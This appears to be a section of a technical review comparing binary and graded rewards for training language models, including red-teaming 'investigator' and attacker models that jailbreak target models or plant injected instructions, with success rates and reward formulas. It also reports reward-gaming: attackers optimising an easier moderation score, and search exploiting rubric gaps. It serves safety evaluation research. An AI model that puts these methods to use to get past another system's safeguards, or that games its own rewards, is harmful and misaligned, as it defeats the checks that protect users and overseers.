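Ahmadi and colleagues did not train a model on the binary reward. Their final results therefore compare different graded rewards, tested on 500 held-out questions:

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.362 |
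| Sum of criteria, with fixed weights for each category | 0.396 |
| One overall rating from a judge that sees all the criteria | 0.412 |
| Hybrid | 0.498 |
| Complexity-aware | 0.502 |

Another graded reward, labeled "Neural", was above zero for every answer and had a correlation of 0.95 with the rubric score. The model trained on it was not significantly better than the base model (p = 0.38). Evidently, a reward can vary a lot and agree closely with the rubric on stored answers, yet improve the model very little when used for training.

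The study attributes part of the complexity-aware reward's better performance to its bonus for long rubrics, which is supposed to produce larger updates on hard questions. The bonus cannot have this effect, because all six answers in a group share a rubric and so get the same multiplier, which the division in the advantage formula cancels. The hybrid reward has no such bonus and did equally well.

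Answer length is another possible explanation. The hybrid and complexity-aware models took almost 10 seconds per answer, compared with about 6 for the other trained models, and Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that shorter answers may cover fewer criteria. The same judge model scored both the training and test answers, so any bias toward long answers would have affected both. A clinician considered 61 percent of 56 answers from the complexity-aware model clinically acceptable but did not review answers from the other models.

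### More signal, but in which direction?

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model on a binary reward. Their model rewrites a user's question so that a fixed search system will find passages containing the answer. They used groups of eight and kept the model, data and training budget the same for every reward.

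The binary reward was 1 if the top results included a passage with the answer. The second reward divided a single retrieval metric into several bands. The third, a dense composite, gave more credit for finding several such passages and for ranking them higher, with a penalty if the rewrite dropped important words from the question or was badly formatted.

The last reward blended this composite with a judge's score on four criteria: whether the rewrite kept the user's intent, named the important entities, was specific, and was well formed. To write this rubric, the researchers asked experts to grade about 100 rewrites and explain their grades.

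Before training, Bansal and colleagues measured the share of groups in which rewards varied. The table shows this share alongside recall after training, which is the share of questions for which the search found the answer in its top 3 or top 10 passages.

| Method | Groups with variation | Recall at 3 | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | n/a | 71.91% | 83.32% |
| Rewriting from a few examples, no training | n/a | 67.90% | 80.60% |
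| Binary reward | 6.5% | 67.96% | 80.82% |
| Single retrieval metric | 17.5% | 68.54% | 80.95% |
| Dense composite | 41.4% | 71.94% | 81.96% |
| Composite and expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.00% | 83.94% |

The composite reward produced a usable signal in more than six times as many groups as the binary reward. But the trained model found the answer in the top 3 results no more often than a search with the original question, and less often in the top 10. Bansal and colleagues therefore distinguish a reward's density, which determines whether a group produces an update, from its content, which determines what the model learns from that update.

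The best evidence for this distinction is that adding the expert rubric raised recall at 3 by 2 points, although it raised the share of groups with variation by only about 3 percentage points. Three weights for the rubric gave similar results, between 73.62 and 74.00 percent. Two judges not used in training rated the final answers slightly higher with the rubric than without it, at about 0.755 and 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1.

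The composite reward still beat the binary reward by 4 points, so density may have had some effect. But the two rewards also differ in content. The composite rewards a rewrite for keeping the question's words, so the model may have recovered much of the lost performance simply by changing the question less.

The binary reward seems to have failed because most groups contained only successes, whereas the usual concern for an investigator is groups that contain only failures. All eight rewrites failed in 18.3 percent of groups, but 93.5 percent of groups had no variation in reward. If the two measurements are comparable, all eight rewrites succeeded in about three quarters of groups. The graded reward therefore mostly separated good rewrites from better ones, while an investigator at the start of training needs a reward that separates failures from one another.

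*ARES* (2026) provides further evidence that content matters. With the same data and GRPO setup, the average result was 49.53 when the judge gave an overall score without a rubric, 51.79 with a generic rubric, and 52.69 with rubrics written for each question. In the heart study, by contrast, one overall rating did about as well as adding up separate criteria. That judge could see the criteria when it gave its rating, so showing the judge a rubric may matter more than having it score each item separately.

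### Experiments in which the binary reward wins or ties

*AdvancedIF* (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow detailed instructions, with a judge that checked each response against a rubric. An all-or-nothing reward raised the model's average test score from 51.4 to 58.1. A reward equal to the share of criteria met raised it only to 53.6. The paper reports an average of 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two, but the mixture's three category scores average 52.8, so it is unclear whether the mixture ranked second or last among the three rewards.

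Two features of this experiment favor the binary reward. The test counts a response as successful only if it meets every criterion, as the binary reward does. The model also started with a success rate of about one half on the test, so if the training prompts were similarly difficult, most groups would have contained both successes and failures.

The results also vary greatly by category. On complex instructions within a single message, the graded reward lowered the score from 60.7 to 49.8. On instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, it raised the score from 51.0 to 64.4, while the binary reward reached 56.4. Each reward has only one set of scores, so it is hard to know how much of this variation would recur in a second run.

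The match between the binary reward and the test is a more convincing explanation than the one *AdvancedIF* suggests, which is that the judge's mistakes on individual criteria may add noise to the graded reward. The same mistakes also affect the binary reward. If the judge wrongly rejected each of eight criteria 5 percent of the time, independently, a perfect response would earn an average of 0.95 under the graded reward but would pass the all-or-nothing rule only 66 percent of the time.

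That explanation does not fit the results in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which compared rewards for reducing false statements. The graded reward was the share of a response's claims that retrieved documents supported. The binary reward was 1 if a verifier found no contradiction between the response and the documents. The test for long answers measured the share of incorrect claims, which is much closer to the graded reward. Yet 45.8 percent of claims were incorrect after training on the binary reward, against 51.7 percent after training on the graded one.

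The binary reward also did less damage to other abilities. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell by 1.4 percent with the binary reward and by 22.8 percent with the graded one. Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that partial credit lets a model raise its score through changes in style that mislead the scorer. But some of the difference may come from the verifier, because the graded reward involves extracting and checking each claim, while the binary one involves comparing the whole response with the documents in a single step.

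*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) changed only the reward and found almost no difference in scores. The binary reward required the model's answer to match the reference answer exactly, while the graded reward measured how many words the two shared. Average exact-match scores across five question-answering tests were 48.0 with the binary reward and 48.2 with the graded one.

This experiment used PPO, an older method in which a second network predicts the expected reward, so a tie within a group doesn't remove the signal. The graded reward therefore loses one of the main advantages it has over a binary reward under GRPO, although a model that always failed would still learn very little once the second network had learned to predict zero.

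The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends binary rewards only for tasks that are truly pass or fail and on which the model already succeeds sometimes. The evidence supports this as a warning against binary rewards when success is rare, but "sometimes" is too vague to be a threshold, since a 3.9 percent success rate was not enough for the math problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off in which denser rewards speed up learning but may miss the overall quality of a response. The false-statement experiment fits that description, although its graded reward also did worse on factual accuracy.

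### An attacker trained with both formats

*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the experiment closest to elicitation. It trained a policy to choose attack actions against one target model, Qwen3-8B, and kept the training budget and available actions fixed. The attack success rate was 88 percent when the reward was a judge's score from 0 to 10, and 82 percent when it was a binary reward for success.

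This favors the graded reward only slightly. On a test with 100 requests, for example, a 6-point difference would barely exceed its standard error of about 5 points. The paper's own attention-guided reward reached 96 percent, so changing what the reward measured helped at least as much as replacing the binary label with a judge's score.

The experiment also avoids the hardest part of an investigator's task, which is finding a first success. Random actions already succeeded 64 percent of the time, so the policy had plenty of successes to learn from. An investigator has to write its prompts from scratch and may find none that work in its first few hundred attempts. The experiment also used PPO, so it provides no direct evidence about zero-variance groups in GRPO.

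### What may not carry over to elicitation

The link between variation in rewards and learning should apply to any investigator trained with GRPO, but the amount of variation may be very different. In the question-answering experiments, the judge scores a response written by the model in training, and even a mediocre answer about chest pain will usually contain something useful. An investigator's reward depends on another model's response, and that model may refuse. Even in the heart study, 37.8 percent of the answers earned zero under the linear score, and a target that refuses nearly every attempt would produce even less variation in graded rewards.

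In another version of the math experiment, training stalled on partial credit, the risk that Shang and colleagues analyzed. Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, which reduced its success rate to zero. Training with the graded reward then raised its average reward to nearly 0.6, the most a response can earn under their formula without the correct answer, but the model still never solved the problem in the final test.

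Clay and colleagues interpret the rising reward as the model relearning the intermediate steps. When training an investigator, the same curve could mean that the target often hedges or partly agrees but never shows the full behavior. The investigator may also be less likely than the math model to get past that point, because training can change the math model's own answers but leaves the target's weights fixed.

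## Training reports from Transluce's investigator agents

The reward for Transluce's investigators depends on a target that may never show the behavior, however many prompts they write. Most of the experiments above avoid this difficulty. Transluce's researchers have tried several rewards that vary more than a pass-or-fail label. These rewards made it easier to tell failures apart, but the investigators did not always learn from them.

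### Ranking prompts by the judge's confidence

Li and colleagues, a team that included Transluce researchers, use the logarithm of the verdict probability as the reward. To turn it into training data, they have the investigator write several candidate prompts (five in their experiment with web pages). They then draw random pairs of candidates and label the higher scorer in each pair the winner. Direct preference optimization changes the investigator to maximize

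$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(x_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(x_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_l)}\right)$$

Here π(x) is the probability that the investigator writes prompt *x*, and π_ref(x) is the same probability before the current round of training. The winner is x_w and the loser is x_l. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the investigator may drift from π_ref. The formula favors changes that make the winner more probable and the loser less probable. The updated investigator then writes new candidates for the next round.

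The formula does not include the scores, so a pair with verdict probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 percent has the same effect as a pair with 1 and 90 percent. With a binary reward and a success rate of 1 percent, only about 5 percent of sets of five candidates would contain both a success and a failure to compare.

As with standardized advantages, the drawback is that a trivial difference counts as much as a real one. In an experiment on eliciting exact strings, Li and colleagues found that too many rounds could be harmful. Performance sometimes fell sharply after initial gains, and the investigator began to write gibberish. They think this probably happened because its candidates had lost most of their variety.

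The simplest way to use the verdict probability is in a single stage, where the investigator writes a prompt, the target responds, and the judge's score determines which prompts succeed. Li and colleagues tried this in an early experiment with rubrics based on ordinary conversations. They took prompts from a chat dataset, collected the target's responses, and had another model write a question about each response. The investigator then had to find a prompt whose response would make the judge give a specified answer to that question.

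| Method | Mean log verdict probability | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.13 | 32% |
| One-stage preference training | −1.13 | 32% |
| Two-stage preference training | −0.70 | 50% |
| Original prompts from the dataset | −0.77 | 46% |

One-stage training failed to improve the supervised model, so a continuous score alone was not enough to make learning work. A lack of successes is unlikely to explain this, because the supervised model already had a typical verdict probability of 32 percent.

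In the two-stage method, a first model starts with supervised training on the target's own responses, then learns to write responses that the judge would accept. The investigator then looks for a prompt that makes the target likely to write one of those exact responses. Its reward is the log probability that the target assigns to the response, which the researchers can calculate even if the target would write something else.

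This may explain much of the difference. In the one-stage formulation, the target uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. A prompt could therefore make the desired response far more likely without changing the target's response. The judge's score would then stay the same, while the second-stage reward would rise.

The two-stage method also adds another trained model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Li and colleagues didn't test a binary version of either method. The two-stage investigator's lead over the original prompts is hard to interpret, because the investigator may have found better prompts or its first model may have learned what kind of response this judge scores highly. The scores are averages over attempts, and the success rate within 25 attempts can be much higher.

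### When nearly every response gets the lowest score

In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (June 2025), Transluce used investigator agents to look for behaviors that are rare in ordinary use. The agents had to write realistic prompts for open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In one case, a model encouraged self-harm in response to an ordinary-seeming message.

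In a November 2025 talk, Schwettmann described the reward signal for such behaviors as "pretty, pretty sparse". A finer scale does not help when nearly all responses get the lowest score. If a target shows the behavior in one in 10,000 responses, a group of 128 attempts would contain an example only about 1.3 percent of the time.

Transluce's solution was the propensity bound, or PRBO, which takes its examples from a second model. This model, called the proposal, is a version of the target that the researchers have steered to show the behavior more often. The judge scores the proposal's response, and a correction accounts for how unlikely the original target would be to write it. As Burzyński and colleagues give the formula, the reward for prompt *x* and response *y* is

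$$R(x,y) = \lambda S(x,y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)$$

where S is the judge's score, p is the probability of the response under the original target, q is its probability under the proposal, and λ sets the weight of the score.

Suppose the proposal gives a fully successful response to each of two prompts. The difference in log probabilities is −40 for the first prompt and −25 for the second. The original target would almost certainly behave normally in both cases, so its own responses would earn the same score. The second prompt gets a higher propensity bound because it brings the target closer to the behavior.

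The name comes from a mathematical guarantee. Averaged over the proposal's responses, the reward can never exceed

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[e^{\lambda S(x,y)}\right]$$

which depends only on the original target. Burzyński and colleagues shift the judge's scores to run from −100 to 0 and set λ to 1.1. If such a judge gave only the two extreme scores, the exponential would be 1 for a success and practically 0 for a failure, and the expression would be almost exactly the logarithm of the target's success rate. The propensity bound could therefore turn even a pass-or-fail judge into a continuous reward, because much of the gradation comes from the probabilities of the two models. The price is that the researcher needs access to those probabilities.

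### Partial credit on six criteria

Transluce went back to rewarding investigators on the judge's own scale in *Automatically Jailbreaking Frontier Language Models with Investigator Agents* (September 2025). It trained investigators on 48 kinds of dangerous request that a target should refuse. Because a binary signal was too sparse, the judge gave partial credit for meeting some of six criteria. The reported success rate counted only responses with a perfect score.

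Each training step covered 8 tasks with 128 samples per task, or 1,024 attempts. Against the open-weight target GPT-oss-20b, investigators reached a success rate of 91 percent when the reward was the judge's score for the target's own response, and 90 percent with the propensity bound.

This is useful for work on closed models, since a researcher who can only read a target's responses can still use the judge's score. It also surprised the Transluce team, because sampled scores had done much worse on the self-harm behaviors. They suggested that the 48 tasks, which varied in difficulty, had acted as a curriculum, so that an investigator could learn on the easy tasks how to write prompts that worked on the harder ones.

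The September project also introduced a way to combine the two rewards. For each prompt, the researchers sample one response from the proposal and one from the original target. The investigator's reward is the larger of the propensity bound for the proposal's response and λS for the target's response, minus log 2. The proposal supplies most of the useful information early in training, but the target's own responses can do so later.

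In the released code, the target's own response counts toward this combined reward only if the judge gives it at least half marks. Burzyński and colleagues tested this rule on a single difficult behavior. All six settings with the rule ended with an average judge score of zero. Without it, one setting reached a 19.9 percent success rate and another 0.8 percent, while the other four also ended at zero. Small amounts of partial credit might therefore be useful early in training. However, each setting was apparently run only once, and results for this kind of training vary greatly between runs.

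### Testing the curriculum explanation

If easier tasks helped the September investigators with harder ones, training on a hard behavior alone should work less well, and training on a mixture of tasks should fail if the target makes all of them hard. Burzyński and colleagues provide evidence on both predictions, using 47 of the Transluce behaviors and a judge that also gives partial credit for six criteria.

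Transluce trained investigators jointly on 8 of the behaviors and tested them on the other 39. "Direct training" in the table means that the reward is the judge's score for the original target's response. The figures are average success rates per attempt on the 39 test behaviors, with three runs per method.

| Target | Direct training | Propensity bound |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% |
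| gemma-4-31b-it | 7.0% | 60.0% |

The result for gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of Transluce's target, is similar to the September finding. But direct training on the same tasks mostly failed against gemma-4-31b-it. Two of the three runs had almost no success, so the third must have averaged about 21 percent. A varied set of tasks is evidently not enough unless the investigator can succeed at some of them early.

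The gap between the two targets may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the judge was also gpt-oss-120b, and other judges tended to give that model's responses lower scores. Direct training also had an advantage over the propensity bound, because its investigators had first received some training not to refuse the task.

Some of the success against gpt-oss-120b can be explained without a curriculum. Burzyński and colleagues also trained separate investigators on one behavior each, so these had no easier tasks to learn from. They chose four behaviors for this because they were difficult to elicit from gemma-4-31b-it. Training directly against gpt-oss-120b reached success rates of 86, 89 and 91 percent on three of the behaviors and zero on the fourth. Many of the 47 behaviors could be elicited from gpt-oss-120b before any reinforcement learning. If gpt-oss-20b was similarly vulnerable,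 the sampled score may have worked in September largely because behaviors were easy to elicit from the target.

The explanation could matter more for harder behaviors. For gpt-oss-120b, the researchers chose four behaviors that had produced no success in 5,120 attempts each. Training directly on each one alone reached 16 percent on one and zero on the other three. The high average after joint training doesn't show that these four benefited from the easier tasks, since the many easy behaviors could account for most of it.

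The propensity bound offers better evidence that tasks help one another. It had the highest average success rates after joint training, but training on single behaviors almost always failed, partly because those behaviors were harder. Having fewer attempts per step could also have contributed, so Burzyński and colleagues repeated the training on one behavior with groups of 256 instead of 64, which matched the number of attempts in a joint training step. All three runs still failed.

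At the end of many of the failed runs, the investigator was still refusing to write the prompts. Investigators trained on several behaviors overcame this, so some of what they learned from the mixture may have been to attempt the task at all, rather than how to elicit a hard behavior. But refusals don't fully explain the difference, because only one of three runs had any success when the researchers removed the investigator's refusals before training it on the single behavior.

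Burzyński and colleagues also deliberately built a curriculum, called Curriculum of Models, that keeps the behavior fixed and changes the target. Training starts against a version of the target that rarely refuses, then moves through stricter and stricter versions to the original. The investigator advances whenever a group's average judge score reaches 60 out of 100.

For the four hardest behaviors on gpt-oss-120b, the success rates were:

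| Behavior | Direct training | Propensity bound | Curriculum of Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Second | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Third | 16% | 0% | 59% |
| Fourth | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The curriculum had a higher average than direct training in all 12 tested combinations of behavior and target, even though its investigators did not get the preliminary training used in direct training. Both methods use the same judge and the same partial credit, so the improvement must come from something other than the score format. But some of the gains were tiny, and several runs against gemma-4-31b-it never succeeded.

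The steps also have to be small enough. All three runs on a test behavior reached the original target and then failed there when only one intermediate version separated it from the easiest target. Runs with four intermediate versions consistently scored well. Moving on too early was also risky. When a group needed an average of only 20 points to advance, one of three runs failed before it reached the original target.

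These results make Transluce's explanation plausible, since they show that gradually increasing difficulty can make an investigator's training succeed when a graded score alone does not. They don't establish how much of the 91 percent was due to this effect and how much to the target being easy from the start.

### What the partial credit may have contributed

None of the Transluce reports includes a run with partial credit removed, and Burzyński and colleagues did not train an investigator on a binary reward either. The September project's figures of 91 and 90 percent both come from graded rewards, so they give no estimate of how a pass-or-fail score would have done under the same conditions.

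A binary reward might have been enough for the easier tasks. If several of them began with success rates above about half a percent, most of their groups of 128 would have provided a signal. The investigator could then have started learning from full successes on those tasks and transferred what it learned to the harder ones.

The third behavior in the last table is the best evidence that partial credit helped. Before training, the investigator had no full success in 5,120 attempts, which suggests a true rate below about 0.06 percent. At that rate, a binary reward would provide a signal in fewer than 4 percent of groups of 64, or at most about 15 of the 400 training steps. With the graded reward, the investigator learned to succeed in all three runs, at rates between 2 and 27 percent. Partial credit is the more likely explanation, though a few lucky successes could have been enough to start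 the learning.

On other behaviors, partial credit did not help the investigator. Direct training failed on all four behaviors chosen for gemma-4-31b-it. In the final test against that target without reasoning, none of the 768 attempts per behavior earned credit for even one criterion. The judge gives no credit for a response that merely avoids a refusal or discusses the topic in general terms. This strictness keeps the score meaningful, but it also means that the graded reward can provide no more signal than a binary one where the investigator most needs help.

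There is also evidence that training can get stuck on partial credit, as Shang and colleagues predicted on theoretical grounds. The next table shows the share of attempts that met at least the stated number of criteria. It covers the four behaviors that Burzyński and colleagues chose for gemma-4-31b-it and also used in single-behavior training against gpt-oss-120b.

| Reward and behavior | At least 1 | At least 3 | At least 4 | All 6 |
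|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity bound, behavior A | 93.4% | 77.0% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Propensity bound, behavior B | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Propensity bound, behavior C | 90.8% | 22.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Propensity bound, behavior D | 57.9% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct training, behavior A | 93.5% | 93.5% | 92.6% | 86.1% |
| Direct training, behavior B | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Direct training, behavior C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
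| Direct training, behavior D | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.6% | 91.4% |

With the propensity bound, the investigator for behavior A usually elicited responses that met three of the six criteria, but hardly ever all six. The target was capable of the full behavior, because direct training elicited it in 86 percent of attempts. Direct training also gave partial credit, but its investigators either reached full success or made no progress. Training with partial credit can therefore stall partway, but doesn't always.

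One possible reason for the difference is that the propensity bound rewards both meeting the criteria and making a response more likely. If the six criteria have equal weight, each is worth about 18 units of reward when λ is 1.1. For a long response, a change in the log-probability difference can easily be larger than that. An investigator might then gain more reward by raising the probability of a mediocre response than by eliciting a better one. The reward may not be the only cause, because the direct runs began with an investigator that was willing to attempt the task.

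The deliberate curriculum sometimes stalled in a similar way. For one behavior on gemma-4-31b-it without reasoning, after training, 78.5 percent of attempts met at least four of the six criteria, but only 0.4 percent met all six. The rule for advancing may have allowed this. If the criteria have equal weight, an investigator that always meets four averages about 67 points, enough to pass every stage without a full success. A researcher could keep the graded reward for training but require some full successes before the investigator advances.

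### A later judge that returns to yes or no

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Transluce project, catalogs more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six open-weight models. Its judge has a stricter output format, answering a series of yes-or-no questions that determine whether the behavior is present. People reviewed the results, and the team revised the questions over several rounds, partly because automated search kept exploiting gaps in the rubrics.

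Chowdhury and colleagues used two kinds of search. One uses access to a model's internals to evolve prompts toward a behavior, and the other generates and tests prompts in large numbers. A yes-or-no verdict suits the second method well, because the search only has to recognize successes, not learn from failures. They then sampled many more responses to the successful prompts to estimate how often each behavior occurs, and some behaviors appeared in only 1 percent of responses. An investigator in training would have to learn from prompts like these while rarely seeing the behavior.

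## Reward formulas in other trained red-teaming models

Several groups besides Transluce train models to write prompts. Most of them work on red teaming, the search for prompts that make a model produce harmful output, and call the prompt-writing model an attacker rather than an investigator. Their papers describe the rewards in enough detail to work out which responses earn credit, but seldom report experiments comparing different rewards.

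### From one classifier to a question for each goal

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of training, with a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. According to *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an investigator trained this way learns to repeat nearly the same successful prompt. Beutel, Xiao and their colleagues at OpenAI had a language model generate a separate goal and criterion for each training example. For instance, if the goal is to make the target recommend daily exercise, the judge answers whether the text urges daily exercise. The reward is the probability the judge assigns to a yes verdict, whereas Li and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability. A rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent therefore adds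 only 0.009 to the reward, so attempts that are almost certain to fail receive nearly the same reward.

For unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues averaged this probability with the score of a general moderation model. They counted an attempt as successful if its highest moderation score passed 0.5, whether or not the response met the specific goal. They also measured success on the goals separately:

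| Training reward | Flagged as unsafe | Met the specific goal |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation score only, as in the older design | 96% | 0% |
| Moderation score with a bonus for novelty | 69% | 1% |
| Average of both scores, single attempts | 89% | 15% |
| Average of both scores, sequences of attempts | 86% | 3% |
| The same, with a bonus for new styles | 79% | 3% |

The last three investigators could earn credit for meeting the goal but rarely met it. This was a reasonable strategy because the reward averaged the moderation and goal scores. A response that the moderation model flagged with certainty earned 0.5 even if it had nothing to do with the goal. An investigator that fully succeeded half the time and earned nothing otherwise would also average 0.5. Beutel and colleagues conclude that the investigator often optimized for the moderation score and largely ignored the goal.

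The goal question can work as a reward when it isn't averaged with an easier question. In a second task, the investigator planted instructions in web pages or other outside material that the target was reading. The goal question was the only measure of success, and trained investigators succeeded in 32 to 42 percent of attempts, up from 2 percent before training. But many of those goals were harmless, such as including a link, so comparing the two tasks doesn't prove that averaging caused the failure on unsafe content.

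The OpenAI reward multiplies the success score by terms for similarity to an example prompt, difference from earlier attempts, and length. Beutel and colleagues found that multiplication was the best way to keep the investigator from giving up on any one aim. But rewards close to zero hurt training, so they kept the length term between 0.5 and 1. They mention that the two success scores could also be multiplied, but they don't report a run that does this.

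Classifier scores remained common for several years. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks five training methods that all use a toxicity classifier for the main reward and differ mainly in how they encourage variety and discourage gibberish. In more recent designs, a general-purpose language model judges whether the response meets a stated goal. *SEMA* (2026) trains investigators to plan whole conversations and has a judge rate the target's last response from 0 to 10 on intent alignment, compliance risk and level of detail. Its successor, *SEMA-Auto* (2026), also uses a reward designed to detect drift from the original goal and a format reward between −1 and 0 for output that the software can read.

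### A formula that multiplies by relevance

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, adapted the three ratings from *SEMA*. Their judge gives whole numbers from 0 to 10 for intent alignment (*a*), content harm (*c*) and detail (*d*), and the reward is

$$\frac{a(c+d)}{200}$$

A response that scores 10 on everything earns 1. A harmful and detailed but off-topic response, with scores of (0, 10, 10), earns 0 because the formula multiplies everything by *a*. A detailed, on-topic but harmless response, with scores of (10, 0, 10), still earns 0.5.

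The last result follows from Bullwinkel and colleagues' definition, under which a response must be on-topic and "either harmful or detailed" to earn a reward. They don't report how often harmless responses earned credit this way. It may have been uncommon, since a judge could reasonably give a low intent-alignment score to a response that avoids the harmful part of a request. Less extreme cases seem more likely, such as a response with scores of (7, 1, 9), which would earn 0.35.

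For example, suppose the target behavior is agreeing with a false claim about matadors, and *a* measures whether the response addresses the claim, *c* whether it agrees, and *d* how much detail it gives. A long, accurate correction would earn 0.5. If the other seven responses in its group were refusals that earned 0, its group-relative advantage would be 2.65, the same as for a full success, so the investigator would learn to elicit thorough corrections.

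Moving the behavior score outside the parentheses, as in *c*(*a* + *d*)/200, would prevent this, but a response that showed the behavior on the wrong topic could then earn half credit. Multiplying all three scores would prevent both problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues multiply scores to reward helpful answers to harmless requests, using *ad*/100, so a relevant answer with no detail earns nothing.

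Their training also applies a much stricter standard, ending a conversation early only if the reward exceeds 0.9. Only 3 of the 1,331 possible score combinations meet it: (10, 10, 10), (10, 9, 10) and (10, 10, 9). A harmless response can therefore receive half credit in the update, but it never ends the conversation as a success.

The formula has 101 possible values, which should make ties uncommon among responses that engage with the request. Refusals still tie, because every response with *a* = 0 earns 0. Bullwinkel and colleagues address this with a second reward for the investigator's prompt, based on whether the prompt keeps to the objective, follows the assigned strategy and is coherent. This second reward can vary even if the target refuses every time.

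The algorithm standardizes the two rewards separately within each group, then adds them, giving the prompt reward half as much weight. If all the target's responses earn 0, only the prompt reward affects the result. The investigator then learns to write prompts that the judge scores as well made, which may not bring the target closer to the behavior. For investigators that reason before they answer, a third reward scores the reasoning and is close to zero if the reasoning leads the investigator to abandon the task.

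A different model, the HarmBench classifier, measured final success, so the half credit for harmless detail could not directly raise the reported results. A 14-billion-parameter investigator's success rate on the HarmBench test rose from 33.0 to 79.5 percent with single prompts and from 60.0 to 91.0 percent with conversations of up to five turns. A smaller reasoning model's single-turn success rate rose from 0.5 to 71.0 percent.

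The reasoning model is the best evidence that a graded design can work from a very low starting point. At a success rate of 0.5 percent, about 96 percent of groups of eight would provide no signal under a binary reward. But the model initially tended to refuse to write the prompts, and an extra reward for its reasoning targeted that problem. This reward may have contributed as much to the model's improvement as partial credit for the target's responses did.

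### Five questions and one verdict

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) uses a binary reward for success. The NVIDIA team wanted an investigator that could pursue goals it had never trained on, such as making the target write code that imports nonexistent software packages. For each training goal, a large language model writes five yes-or-no questions, where "yes" indicates that the response achieved the goal, and a judge uses them to decide whether the attempt succeeded. The reward is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure, and −0.2 if the investigator's output is so badly formatted that the software can't extract a prompt.

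Padmakumar and colleagues do not say how five answers become one verdict, and the rule could greatly affect which responses pass. If the judge wrongly answered "yes" to each question 5 percent of the time, independently, a response that should get five "no" answers would pass 23 percent of the time if one "yes" were enough, about 0.1 percent of the time if three were needed, and almost never if all five were. But if the judge also missed 5 percent of the true "yes" answers, requiring all five would reject 23 percent of the responses that should get five.

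The format penalty also lets a group without successes produce an update. If seven prompts fail and an eighth is unreadable, the unreadable one gets an advantage of −2.65 and each failure gets +0.38, assuming the standard GRPO formula. This update trains the investigator to format its output but doesn't favor the failed prompt that came closest to succeeding.

Early experiments compared this reward with one that assigns 0, 0.2 and 1 to the same three outcomes and found no substantial difference. This is unsurprising because the advantage formula standardizes rewards, which leaves only a small difference in where a failure falls between unreadable and successful. It is one sixth of the way in the first version and one fifth in the second. In groups with only two of the three outcomes, the advantages are identical.

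Padmakumar and colleagues tried both Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the target model itself as the judge. They report that using the target was generally more effective. This may be because every target other than Qwen3-8B was a larger model, so the comparison doesn't show that a model is especially good at judging its own responses.

The paper does not break down its results on unseen goals by judge, so it provides little evidence about which kind of judge works better for them. The investigator with the best validation score trained against Gemma-3-12b-it, which also judged its own responses. This investigator succeeded on 85 percent of attempts at familiar goals but only 29.4 percent at unseen goals, compared with 33.9 and 20.9 percent for the untrained model. An investigator whose target and judge were both Qwen3-8B did better on unseen goals, at 37.8 percent. Both investigators used the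 target as the judge, so the difference between them doesn't show which kind of judge is better.

The smaller gain on unseen goals is also hard to interpret because the two sets of goals were scored differently. A larger judge used the generated questions to score the familiar goals, while programmatic detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool, scored the unseen ones. On some unseen goals, every model scored zero because the prompts asked for something slightly different from what the detector checked for.

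A simple binary reward can also reward the wrong behavior. In preliminary runs that used the detectors for training, the malicious-code detector checked only whether the response contained code, and the investigator learned to elicit ordinary scripts. Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant cases of this kind after they switched to many goals and to generated questions, though they made both changes at once.

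### Adding, multiplying or requiring everything

The table applies four rules to the same invented scores for relevance, behavior and detail. The first averages them, the second is the formula from Bullwinkel and colleagues, the third multiplies all three, and the fourth requires at least 7 on each.

| Response | Scores | Average | a(c + d)/200 | Full product | All at least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
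| Full success | 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Off-topic | 0, 10, 10 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed, but without the behavior | 10, 0, 10 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly strong on everything | 7, 7, 7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Moderate on everything | 5, 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 |

An average lets a high score on one criterion make up for a zero on another, so an off-topic response earns more than one that is moderately good on every criterion. The average in the OpenAI reward and the six-criterion judge used by Transluce can have the same effect. The second formula fixes this problem for relevance but not for behavior or detail. It gives a detailed response without the behavior a slightly higher reward than a response that scores 7 on everything.

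The full product and the all-or-nothing rule both give no credit to a response that completely lacks the behavior. For responses that show some of it, the product gives a higher reward for a 5 than for a 3 on every scale, while the all-or-nothing rule counts both as failures. But the product's rewards shrink quickly. Three scores of 3 produce a reward of only 0.027, and standardizing such small rewards magnifies the judge's random errors.

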